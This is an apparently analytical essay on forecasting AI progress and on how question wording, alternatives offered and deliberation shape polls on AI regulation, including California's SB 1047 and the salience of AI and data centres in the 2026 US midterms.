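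Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), another version of the question, requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. Alpöge says in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he guided the approach until near the end, so the proof may never count as a yes under these terms, whatever the Clay Institute decides.

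### Forecasting the economy

Most of these results concern what AI systems can do. Voters and politicians care more about the consequences, which also depend on other things. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about the American economy.

The median respondent in every group expected AI to advance substantially by 2030 but the economy to grow by only 2.5% a year, slightly above the 2.0% that official and private forecasters typically predict for the medium term. The economists, on average, put the chance of moderate or rapid AI progress at 61%. If progress were rapid, with AI surpassing people at most mental and physical tasks, they expected the economy to grow by 3.5% a year and the share of adults working or looking for work to fall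 from 62% to 55% by 2050. The study attributes about half of that fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI.

Two people can disagree about AI's effect on growth because they expect different AI systems or because they expect the same systems to have different effects. For example, suppose three hypothetical forecasters all expect 2% growth without rapid AI progress. The first gives rapid progress a 20% chance and thinks it would bring 3% growth, so her overall forecast is 2.2%. The second agrees about its effect but gives it a 60% chance, so his forecast is 2.6%. The third gives it a 20% chance, like the first, but thinks it would bring 10% growth, so his forecast is 3.6%.

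Karger, Kuusela and colleagues found that experts' disagreements about the long run were mostly like the one between the first forecaster and the third. A good record at predicting benchmark scores would therefore do little to show who is right about jobs and growth. An AI researcher may know more than an economist about how soon a system will be able to do a paralegal's work, but she may not know how many paralegals law firms will then employ. Implementers who have watched firms adopt earlier systems might know, but nobody has scored their forecasts on this question.

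The groups also disagreed more about policy than about forecasts. Among economists, 72% supported retraining workers for an economy with AI, 37% a universal basic income and 14% a government job guarantee. The public supported all three. Since the typical forecasts were so similar, the disagreement over policy probably comes more from values, or from beliefs about whether the policies work, than from different expectations of AI.

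### From benchmarks to catastrophes

Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly in geopolitical tournaments whose questions resolved fairly soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes extending such track records to long-range questions as an open problem. People get better at forecasting through quick, frequent feedback on their errors, which no one has had for forecasts of human extinction.

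Some habits that work well on ordinary questions could be harmful when forecasting extinction. In the tournament, individual forecasters did not outperform a rule that predicts no change. Applied to extinction, that rule would predict survival every year, including the year extinction happened. Forecasters who trust base rates tend to give low probabilities to anything unprecedented. This is usually wise, but it may have led superforecasters to give an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 a 2.3% chance. Experts who expect rapid change tend to overestimate it, as they did in their hydrogen forecasts.

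More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The answers will show whether accuracy over three years predicts accuracy over eight. They will be weaker evidence about forecasts of catastrophe, because someone who correctly predicts when AI becomes powerful can still be wrong about whether anyone can control it.

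Scoring cannot settle the disagreement about extinction itself. The tournament's median estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 were 3% from experts and 0.38% from superforecasters. Asking for percentages may have raised both, but if either figure were exactly right, the other's expected Brier score would be only 0.0007 worse. Even humanity's survival to 2100 would favour the superforecasters by odds of just 1.03 to 1, since the experts' estimate made survival 97% likely and the superforecasters' made it 99.62% likely.

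## How wording, costs and information change support for AI policies

Voters' support for a law, unlike a forecast, can't be checked against later events. Pollsters who ask about an AI bill usually have to describe it first, because few people have read it, and people's answers can depend on the description. When pollsters first described one state bill to Californians in 2024, support ranged from 28% to 77% across polls.

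### Three questions about one bill

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of very large AI models to make plans to prevent mass casualties and damage. According to the magazine The American Prospect, it covered only developers that spent more than $100 million on training a model. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that ignored its own safety plan or fell short of industry best practice, if its model caused harm or imminently threatened public safety.

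AIPI, which campaigns for AI regulation, asked 1,000 Californians about SB 1047 in July 2024, in the same poll that reported tech workers' answers separately. In August, Adam Rosenblatt of the polling firm Bold Decision asked 1,005 likely voters a very different question (*California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, 2024). In September, AIPI polled 1,018 likely voters using questions it had worded jointly with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. AIPI published the results in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

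| What respondents read | July (AIPI) | August (Rosenblatt) | September (AIPI and Ball) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Developers of advanced AI must run safety tests | A new state agency would determine how AI models can be developed | Developers of large models must adopt safety protocols, carry out audits and certify compliance |
| Enforcement | Liability for catastrophic harm if developers did not take appropriate precautions | "Small startup companies" could pay tens of millions of dollars for not implementing "orders from state bureaucrats" | A new state board, and lawsuits by the attorney general |
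| Case for the bill | AI could aid cyberattacks and the making of biological weapons | None | AI could aid cyberattacks and the making of biological weapons |
| Case against | Red tape would harm innovation, push companies out of California and hit small and open-source developers hardest | Companies could leave, taking investment and jobs with them | Power could become concentrated in fewer companies, particularly by harming open-source AI |
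| Support | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| Oppose | 20% | 46% | 25% |
| Neither | 22% not sure | 26% neutral | About 13% |

Rosenblatt's description gave no indication that the bill had anything to do with safety. His mention of small startups was also misleading, since few small companies spend $100 million training one model. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told The American Prospect that the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring".

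AIPI's July question was fairer but not neutral, because it included the opponents' accusation that supporters were "fear mongering", which may have made the opponents sound more hostile than persuasive. Support hardly changed when the joint question omitted that accusation and put the opponents' case first instead of second.

### Who was behind the August poll

Rosenblatt addressed his memo to "Interested Parties" and named no client. The client appears to have been the California Chamber of Commerce, the state's main business lobby. The American Prospect calls the poll the Chamber's own and reports that the Chamber was promoting it just before the final votes on the bill. When the magazine asked about the question's wording, Denise Davis replied for the Chamber that it came directly from language in the bill and highlighted the penalties developers could face.

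The Chamber also had a motive, because it was leading a coalition of business groups against the bill. CalChamber (2024), the Chamber's news service, described the coalition on 9 August, the day Rosenblatt's interviews began. The Chamber also had a working relationship with the pollster, Bold Decision, which was one of two firms that conducted the Chamber's own voter poll that November (CalChamber, *The People's Voice*, 2025).

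Supporters of the bill also commissioned polls. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill, paid for David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), which found 77% support in May. The survey's description of the bill mentioned disruption of the financial system, power cuts and biological weapons, and gave no argument against the bill. After respondents heard more about the bill's main provisions, support rose to 82%.

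If the samples were comparable, at least 49% of voters (77% minus 28%) would have supported the bill as David Binder Research described it but not as Rosenblatt did. Changes in opinion or to the bill between May and August could explain some of the difference. But support in AIPI's polls rose from 59% in July to 70% in late August, so a general loss of support is an unlikely explanation.

### What the joint poll settles

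The joint poll rebuts the charge that AIPI's wording had produced a majority. A sceptic helped write the question, and supporters still outnumbered opponents by 37 points, far more than the poll's margin of error could explain. Rosenblatt's 28% is therefore also a poor estimate of what voters thought after hearing both sides.

Rosenblatt changed almost everything in the wording at once, so the result does not show which part lowered support. To find out, a pollster could randomly include or omit each of three clauses: the safety argument, the fines and the warning about jobs. Comparing the eight resulting versions of the question would show the effect of each clause and each combination.

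The joint poll also doesn't show how firm the support was. Later in the interview, respondents read further arguments, including that AI laws should focus on current harms and that long-term risks were a matter for the national government. After reading them, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. Respondents then read which prominent people and organisations were on each side. The supporters included Elon Musk, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the *Los Angeles Times*, while the opponents included the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and many AI startups. The supporters' lead then narrowed to 48% to 33%.

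The lead fell from 37 points to 26 and then 15. Hearing more from the opponents may have weakened support, as it might during a long campaign. But some of the fall may come from the change of question, because people can agree with one side's arguments without sharing its position on a bill.

Voters can prefer a federal AI law and still want a state law until there is one, which could explain why the polls seem to conflict on whether California should regulate AI. Rosenblatt found that 51% thought AI policies were best addressed at the federal level and 25% at the state level. In the joint poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, while 34% wanted only federal regulation. National polls in 2026 showed the same pattern. When Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked who should lead on regulating AI, 52% said the federal government and 15% the states. Yet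 in AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), only 16% of likely voters wanted to bar states from regulating AI. Half would let states act until Congress did, and another 20% would let them set their own rules with no such limit.

### How a question can create support

One-sided information matters most when people have no prior opinion, because a voter who has never heard of a bill can judge it only by the survey's description. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that polled Americans about AI in 2023, worried that its questions might elicit "pseudo-opinions" of this kind.

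In AIPI's July poll, 38% of respondents said they were not sure how their state legislators should vote on the bill. AIPI also asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, without offering a "not sure" option, and 60% said it was just right. Many of them probably had little basis for judging how aggressive the bill was, and the middle option was an easy answer to give.

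Leaving out a "not sure" option can also change the headline figure. In September 2024, YouGov polled 1,136 registered voters nationwide for Economic Security Project Action, another co-sponsor of the bill, using almost the same description of the bill that David Binder Research had used in California. At first 78% supported the bill, 12% opposed it and 10% were not sure. YouGov then asked whether the governor should sign or reject it, without a "not sure" option, and 80% said sign while 20% said reject. The sponsor's press release was titled *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), but the forced choice had raised support by only two percentage points and opposition by eight.

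Earlier questions can influence answers to later ones. Before mentioning the bill, Rosenblatt told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. The state had only about 18 million payroll jobs at the time. He then asked how important it was for California to lead the AI industry, and 80% called it very or somewhat important. People who had just said this might have felt inconsistent supporting a law that could drive AI companies away.

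Question order does not always matter much. In April 2023 YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics objected that the earlier question would frighten people, so YouGov ran a new poll that asked about extinction first and listed AI among nine possible causes. The share who were at least somewhat concerned about AI was 46% both times. But YouGov changed several things between the two polls, and the effects of those changes could have cancelled out.

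Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, which inflates support just as bogus respondents do when they always answer yes. A pollster can measure this by putting a statement to a random half of the sample and its opposite to the other half. If a fraction *a* of respondents agree with everything, and a share *t* of the rest sincerely hold the view, the shares who agree will be:

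statement: a + (1 − a)t

opposite: a + (1 − a)(1 − t)

If a share a of respondents agree with everything and the rest agree with only one of two opposite statements, the shares agreeing with each statement add up to 1 + a. A pollster who tests both statements can therefore calculate a. In a June 2026 AIPI poll, 82% of likely voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. AIPI did not test the opposite statement. If it had, and 28% had agreed, the total would have been 110%, meaning that 10% of respondents agreed with everything and 80% of the others sincerely held the view. The people who agree with everything would then have raised the result by only two points, from 80% to 82%.

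People can also agree with such statements without giving anything up, as they could with the 2023 extinction statement. In the same poll, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, but AIPI did not say how the switch would work or what it would cost.

### Pausing AI development

In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. In its first poll that April, YouGov told 20,810 adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, and it quoted the leaders' fears. The poll found 69% in favour of a pause and 13% against.

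In its follow-up poll of 1,000 adult citizens, YouGov randomly assigned respondents to one of three wordings:

- With no mention of the letter or any argument, 57% supported a pause and 22% opposed it.
- With the original wording, 61% supported it and 19% opposed it.
- When YouGov added critics' claim that the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with enormous benefits, 60% supported it and 20% opposed it.

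YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, but its experiment could have missed a moderate one. With about 333 people in each group, chance alone could produce a difference of seven or eight points between any two groups. Support for the original wording fell by eight points between the two polls, which were taken at different times, asked different questions beforehand and sampled slightly different populations. That fall was larger than the difference rewording made within one poll.

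Rethink Priorities softened the question further by telling respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, describing the opposing view of other technology leaders, and offering a neutral option. It estimated from 2,444 responses that 51% of adults would support a pause, 25% would oppose one, 20% would be neutral and 4% did not know. Part of the drop in support may come from undecided people choosing the neutral option. Among those who took a side, 67% were in favour, compared with 72% to 76% in YouGov's experiment and 84% in its first poll. That is still a clear majority, which suggests that majority support did not depend on one organisation's wording.

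Similarly worded questions can still produce different results. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 55% were in favour and 41% against. Three months later, Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question and estimated that 70% were in favour and 21% against. Opinion may have changed as AI became better known, or the two samples may have differed.

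### Superintelligence, bans and the alternative on offer

More recently, pollsters have asked about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities at nearly everything. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that published the 2023 letter, had the firm Bryson Gillette survey 2,000 adults in autumn 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. On "superhuman" AI, 64% said either that nobody should ever develop it (30%) or that nobody should develop it until it is confirmed that people can control it and make it safe.

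Bryson Gillette gave respondents long descriptions of the technology and asked about possible benefits as well as risks. Most took both seriously. For example, 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop AI that matches human experts, while 64% thought the risk of such systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways was a good reason not to.

The survey also asked about each approach to development separately, so people could support conflicting approaches. Among respondents who said they worked in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was the most popular approach. More than half supported each, so at least a few people must have supported both. Some of them may have answered carelessly or agreed with whatever they read.

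Two polls from September 2026 also found majorities against superintelligence. In a Bryson Gillette poll of 1,000 registered voters, 58% opposed companies building it, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), which names no client for the survey. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, and found 68% in favour and 25% against. The progressive news site Common Dreams reports this result without naming an outside sponsor. According to Sanders' announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on other advanced AI until a federal regulator has set safety rules. Voters who wanted only one of these measures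 had to accept or reject both.

Support for a ban also depends on the alternative. In June 2026 AIPI asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies for the most advanced AI. One policy would have banned companies from building systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

| Choice offered | Preferred | Rejected | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | Ban, 63% | No regulation, 17% | 20% |
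| Ban or mandatory safety standards | Standards, 66% | Ban, 21% | 13% |
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | Standards, 78% | No regulation, 8% | 14% |

When the alternative was no regulation, 63% of voters chose a ban, but only 21% of the same respondents chose it over mandatory standards. A campaigner could cite the first figure as the level of support for a ban, and an opponent could cite the second. At least 42% of respondents chose the ban over no regulation but not over mandatory standards. They probably chose it to reject an unregulated industry.

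AIPI also found that support for banning local data centres depended on the alternative offered. When the alternative was to allow them with no rules for their AI systems, 57% chose the ban. Only 38% did when the alternative was to allow them with safeguards, which 47% chose. The safeguards option was unusually attractive, however, because it included job protections such as worker retraining as well as safety rules.

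AIPI also reports that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions, and presents this as evidence that the result holds across different wordings. That is reasonable as a claim that a majority exists, but the questions covered different policies, from national-security testing to mandatory standards. The 19-point range therefore reflects both wording and real differences in what people want. AIPI also wrote all eight questions itself, whereas the joint poll with Ball gave a sceptic some control over the questions.

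### Choosing between policy packages

People who answer one question at a time can ask for safety, innovation and low prices without choosing between them. In a conjoint experiment, the pollster makes respondents choose by showing them pairs of policy packages whose features vary at random and asking which package in each pair they prefer. Because the features vary independently, the pollster can estimate how much each one affects the choice.

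Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used this method with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person judged nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed either to make people safer from AI harms or to strengthen AI innovation. Either governments or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply nationally or internationally.

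Proposals aimed at safety were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than those aimed at innovation. Respondents also favoured governments and international rules, but these other two features made about a quarter as much difference.

The 12 points understate how often safety won a direct contest. In about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, so one of them was bound to win whatever people thought of that aim. A 12-point gap means that respondents chose about 56% of all the safety proposals they saw. If *s* is the share of contests between safety and innovation that safety won, then:

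0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × s = 56%

This gives about 61% for *s*. A 61% to 39% preference is clear, but much weaker than the majorities of 80% or more who agree with statements about keeping AI under control.

Careless respondents who agree with everything raise support in an ordinary poll, but those who choose between packages at random pull the result towards 50%. If a fifth of Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents had chosen at random, the others would have preferred safety by about 63% to 37%.

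The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States. It was modest in India and too small to distinguish from chance in China. Americans showed no clear preference between national and international rules, which is a reason to doubt that voters surveyed in 2023 strongly preferred international management.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy's emphasis on innovation conflicts with what Americans want. Their experiment supports this as a claim about broad priorities, but it does not show how much people would give up for safety, because none of the packages had a price. They introduced each topic with a balanced account of benefits and risks, but the packages described "innovation" only in abstract terms, and many people may expect any regulation to be about safety.

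Another experiment could include a drawback among each package's features, such as how long it would delay new medical treatments. If mandatory safety tests made a package 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen, and each year of delay made it 4 points less likely, respondents would on average be treating the tests as worth a three-year delay. A legislator could learn more from this estimate than from another poll showing that most people favour safety.

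### Learning before answering

Another approach is to inform people before asking their views. In summer 2025 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation briefed 1,202 adults on AI, then described a proposal to require tests of AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as whether they get a loan or medical cover. Respondents read and rated five arguments for the proposal and five against, alternating between the two sides. Experts from both sides of the debate had reviewed the text.

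The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that 79% then favoured the tests and 20% opposed them, although majorities of 59% to 69% found each opposing argument convincing. Larger majorities, of 77% to 84%, found the supporting arguments convincing. The opponents' case may therefore have been persuasive on its own, as in Rosenblatt's poll, but not persuasive enough once people had heard the reply.

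Some of that support was mild. Only 70% rated the proposal above 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", so at least 9% of adults favoured a proposal they found no better than tolerable. Many respondents also seem to have found almost any argument convincing, since at least 43% were convinced by both the first argument for the tests and the first argument against them.

The survey had no comparison group that answered without a briefing, so it cannot show what the briefing changed. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the same organisation found 81% support in 2024, but those respondents had also read briefings. The briefing could have influenced people by comparing the tests to the tests for new drugs, which most people already accept.

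In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people answer a survey, receive balanced briefing materials, discuss the issue in small groups, put questions to experts and then answer the survey again. A control group answers both surveys without taking part in the discussions. Suppose support for licensing AI models rises from 50% to 62% among participants and from 50% to 54% in the control group, where the rise is perhaps due to something in the news. The estimated effect of deliberating is then 12 − 4 = 8 points.

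In October 2025, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab used the method to consult people on a Colorado law about AI in decisions on work, health care and housing. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a national group of 202 participants and 273 controls, and a Colorado group of 52 participants and 67 controls. At these sizes, the margin of error on the difference between participants' and controls' final answers would be about 9 points nationally and 18 in Colorado. Adjusting for people's initial answers would reduce these margins, but only large changes would be detectable in Colorado.

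The following month the lab brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical and financial tasks, but were open to this if a person had to approve the final action. An ordinary poll asking whether people trust AI with their money would probably not have revealed that condition. The lab's partners included Meta, Microsoft and other companies with a commercial interest in agents, although academics and nonprofits checked the briefing materials for balance.

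The main objection to all these methods is that participants no longer resemble the electorate. Most voters will never read ten arguments about AI testing, let alone spend hours discussing them. In an article by Democracy.community, James Fishkin, who devised the deliberative poll in 1988, attributes this to "rational ignorance". A person with one voice among millions has little reason to study an issue, but someone in a group of ten has good reason to. A legislator who votes for an AI law because informed citizens supported it could still be voted out by people who know the law only from an opponent's advertisement.

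In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin asks whether deliberation could also change elections, using an experiment that followed up with participants a year later, at the American midterms. Even if participants did vote differently, the effect on an election would be negligible unless a large part of the electorate deliberated, so he is interested in automating the discussions.

Deliberative polls are therefore useful to a legislator who wants to know what her constituents would favour if they had time to think. If she wants to predict how they will react to an actual campaign, she would do better to test the slogans, messengers and attacks they are likely to encounter. Rosenblatt's question was a poor measure of what Californians thought about Senate Bill 1047, but it may have been a fair test of how they would respond if they heard only from its opponents.

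## How much AI weighs in how people vote

A politician can disagree with most of her voters about AI without losing votes. Their opinion gives her a reason to act only if some of them see a difference between the candidates on AI and care enough about it to switch candidates, or to vote when they would otherwise have stayed home.

In a hypothetical district, 70% of voters favour regulating AI and 30% oppose it. A quarter of each side care a great deal about the issue, 40% of those people know that the candidates disagree on it, and a fifth of those who know would abandon the candidate they would otherwise choose. Supporters of regulation who would switch then make up 70% × 25% × 40% × 20% = 1.4% of all voters, and opponents who would switch make up 0.6%. Only 2% of voters would change their vote because of AI, and not all in the same direction.

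Suppose 70% of voters support AI regulation, 2% would switch candidates over it, and those 2% are divided in the same proportion. In an otherwise tied race, a candidate who backs regulation against an opponent who doesn't would gain 1.4% of the vote and lose 0.6%, winning by 50.8% to 49.2%. That would decide a close race but make no difference in a district that one party usually wins by 20 points. The result also depends on who would switch. If 1.5% of voters were opponents of regulation whose jobs depended on AI companies, and only 0.5% were supporters, she would lose by 51% to 49% despite agreeing with 70% of voters. If both candidates backed regulation, nobody would have a reason to switch.

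### Opinion on regulation in autumn 2026

Polls taken shortly before the November 2026 midterm congressional elections show that most Americans wanted tighter control of AI. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. In *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (2026) report a University of Southern California (USC) survey of 2,980 people, in which 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. AP-NORC also conducted a poll in September on the pace of AI development.

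| Poll | View | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September (Labow) | AI is developing too quickly in the US | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Navigator, October (Navigator Research) | Want more regulation of AI | 66% | 74% | 61% |
| USC, October (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin) | Government does too little to regulate AI | 76% | 86% | 68% |

A fourth poll, by Reuters/Ipsos, had similar results. According to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), most voters thought President Donald Trump's administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough, and wanted new regulations.

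The three polls in the table found majorities in both parties, and the Democratic majorities were 13 to 22 points larger. Most heavy AI users agreed too. In the USC survey, 73% of daily users said the government did too little, and in Navigator's poll, 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation.

However, the polls asked different questions. AP-NORC asked about the speed of AI development, and a person can think AI is moving too fast without trusting the government to slow it down. Navigator asked whether there should be more or less regulation. USC asked whether the government was doing too little, which also gives people a chance to criticise a government they dislike. That could explain part of the ten-point gap between the USC and Navigator results.

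Reuters/Ipsos named the Trump administration and Congress, so its result probably depends even more on what people think of them. AP-NORC found that 31% of adults approved of how Trump was dealing with AI. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same overall approval rating for him, 30%, in a Pew survey of 5,062 adults a few days later. Many people may have judged his record on AI by their general opinion of him.

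Navigator's 66% was six points higher than in December 2025. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, chance alone could produce a difference of four or five points, so the rise is probably real but could be small.

A candidate who promises "more regulation" must also decide who will regulate AI. Navigator asked people to pick up to three bodies they most trusted to do this. Independent experts were chosen by 48%, a new federal agency by 33%, and AI companies and an international organisation by 21% each. No option had a majority, even though people could choose several. Voters who agree on more regulation could therefore disagree about any particular plan.

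### Ways of measuring salience

Salience is how much an issue matters to a voter compared with other issues, and estimates of it vary widely with the question asked. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October NBC News poll in which 3% of voters called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country. Navigator asked people to choose the five issues the president and Congress should focus on, and 21% included AI. After the election, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that AI data centres had been a major factor for over half of voters.

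These results can all be right. If every voter ranked AI fifth among the issues they care about, nobody would name it as the most important issue, everybody would include it in their top five, and most might well call it a major factor in their vote.

Asking people to name the most important issue forces them to choose, as an election does, but hides the issues they rank second or lower. It also doesn't show whether the issue they name affects their vote. A committed Democrat may name the state of democracy and still have no intention of ever voting Republican. A small percentage in such a poll doesn't prove that an issue is harmless to politicians, since the 3% who named data centres are a larger group than the 2% who decided the invented race.

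Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 midterms approach economy is front and center* (2026) asked registered voters an open question about which one issue they most wanted local candidates for Congress to talk about. Respondents answered in their own words, so the pollster could not suggest an issue or leave one off a list. Economic answers made up 29%, government ethics and reform 9%, and immigration 7%. AI was not among the subjects that at least 4% of voters named.

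The result depends partly on how the pollster sorts the answers. Someone worried that a new data centre will raise her electricity bill might say "the cost of living", and Pew would count her under the economy. The poll is also somewhat old, since it ran from 6 to 12 July (Butler, 2026, *Economic issues are driving voter choice in 2026 midterms*) and AI rose quickly as a priority after that.

An open-ended question works best before any mention of AI. The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked its open-ended question third in an October poll of 1,381 registered voters, well before the questions on the speed and regulation of AI.

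The share of voters choosing AI in Navigator's top-five question rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, an increase far too large to be chance. In October, AI was level with crime and taxes but still well behind inflation (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and healthcare (41%). *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities in Gallup's polling. In the spring, 6% of senior congressional staff surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues, while 93% expected inflation to be.

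Pollsters can also ask about each issue separately. In *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, Hartig (2026) reports that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. This format captures concerns that are missed when voters can name only one issue, but it lets them call everything very important. Asking whether something was a "major factor" has the same weakness, and people who have just voted may name an issue to justify a choice they would have made anyway. For example, a lifelong Democrat who dislikes data centres can honestly call them a major factor even if nothing would have made her vote Republican.

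None of these questions measures how a candidate's support would change if she changed her position on AI. A conjoint experiment can, if respondents choose between fictional politicians instead of policy packages, and the politicians vary in party and in their positions on AI and other issues. Suppose that backing mandatory safety tests makes people 8 percentage points more likely to choose a candidate when both candidates belong to the same party, but only 1 point more likely when they belong to different parties. A politician could conclude that AI matters in her primary, where voters choose among members of one party, but hardly at all in the general election.

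Such experiments tend to exaggerate an issue's effect because every respondent reads the candidates' positions, while many real voters never learn them. If only a quarter of voters knew their candidates' positions, the 8-point effect might shrink to about 2 points in a real primary. A pollster could estimate how much the effect would shrink by asking voters what their own candidates have said about AI.

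### The November 2026 midterms

Data centres were prominent in the midterm campaign, and Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who ended long Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia had taken hard-line positions against data centres. Voters also decided 41 local measures on data centres. The side favouring limits won 40 of them according to the election website Ballotpedia, cited in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), and 39 according to Reason.

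The results of the main voter surveys can seem to conflict on how much AI mattered because the surveys asked different questions. The Associated Press asked voters to choose the most important issue facing the country. About four in ten chose the economy and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). CBS asked about data centres by name, and over half of voters said they were a major factor.

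AP's result cannot show how voters ranked AI if AI was not one of the answer options. Even if it was, no more than about three in ten voters can have chosen it, because the rest chose the economy or democracy. The NBC poll from October is better evidence because it recorded data centres as an answer, and only 3% gave it. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) also reports that the economy and living costs came well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey before the election.

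AP also asked what had been crucial to people's votes, and about half said the cost of living and government corruption, according to EconoTimes' *Four in 10 Voters Said Their Congressional Vote Was Meant to Oppose Trump* (2026). Data centres could therefore be one of several major factors for most voters.

NBC's and CBS's exit polls both found that a majority of voters considered data centres important to their vote. The two results may not be independent, because American television networks have long shared exit-poll interviews.

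#### Did data centres change votes?

CBS News (2026) found that most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats. In Ohio, where data centres were an issue in the Senate race, it reported that opponents of local ones voted for the Democrat, Sherrod Brown. But Democrats oppose data centres more often than Republicans do, so this pattern would appear even if data centres had changed no votes.

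ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) gives the party identification and votes of about 79,500 people. Survey researchers at the University of Massachusetts asked 1,000 adults in August whether they opposed a local data centre, and published their analysis in Talking Points Memo.

| Party identification | Share of voters | Voted Democratic | Opposed a local data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
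| Democrats | 34% | 98% | 76% |
| Independents and others | 33% | 56% | 67% |
| Republicans | 33% | 6% | 52% |

Suppose that, within each of these groups, opponents of data centres voted just like everyone else. The Democratic share among all opponents would then be:

(0.34 × 0.76 × 0.98 + 0.33 × 0.67 × 0.56 + 0.33 × 0.52 × 0.06) / (0.34 × 0.76 + 0.33 × 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.52) ≈ 59%

The same calculation gives 43% for everyone else. Party loyalty alone could therefore produce a 16-point gap, and only a clearly larger one would suggest that data centres influenced votes. The calculation is approximate because it applies adults' opinions in August to people who voted in November. It would also miss people who had already left the Republican Party over data centres and become independents.

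Other evidence for an effect has similar problems. In a Hart Research poll publicised by the advocacy group Climate Power, battleground voters favoured Democrats by 21 points on data centres (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*, 2026). But *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all issues* (Knox, 2026) reports that voters polled by NBC preferred Democrats on most other subjects too. In Pew's survey, 44% of registered voters saw their vote as a vote against Trump. Democrats had so many advantages that it is hard to attribute the result to any one of them.

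Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost were boosters. That links being a booster to losing only if boosters were less common among the Republicans who kept their seats. If 85% of all House Republicans were boosters, 15 picked at random would include about 13. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews defeated Senator Darlene Graham after attacking her over data centres, but Andrews's advertisements also tied Graham to Trump and the cost of living.

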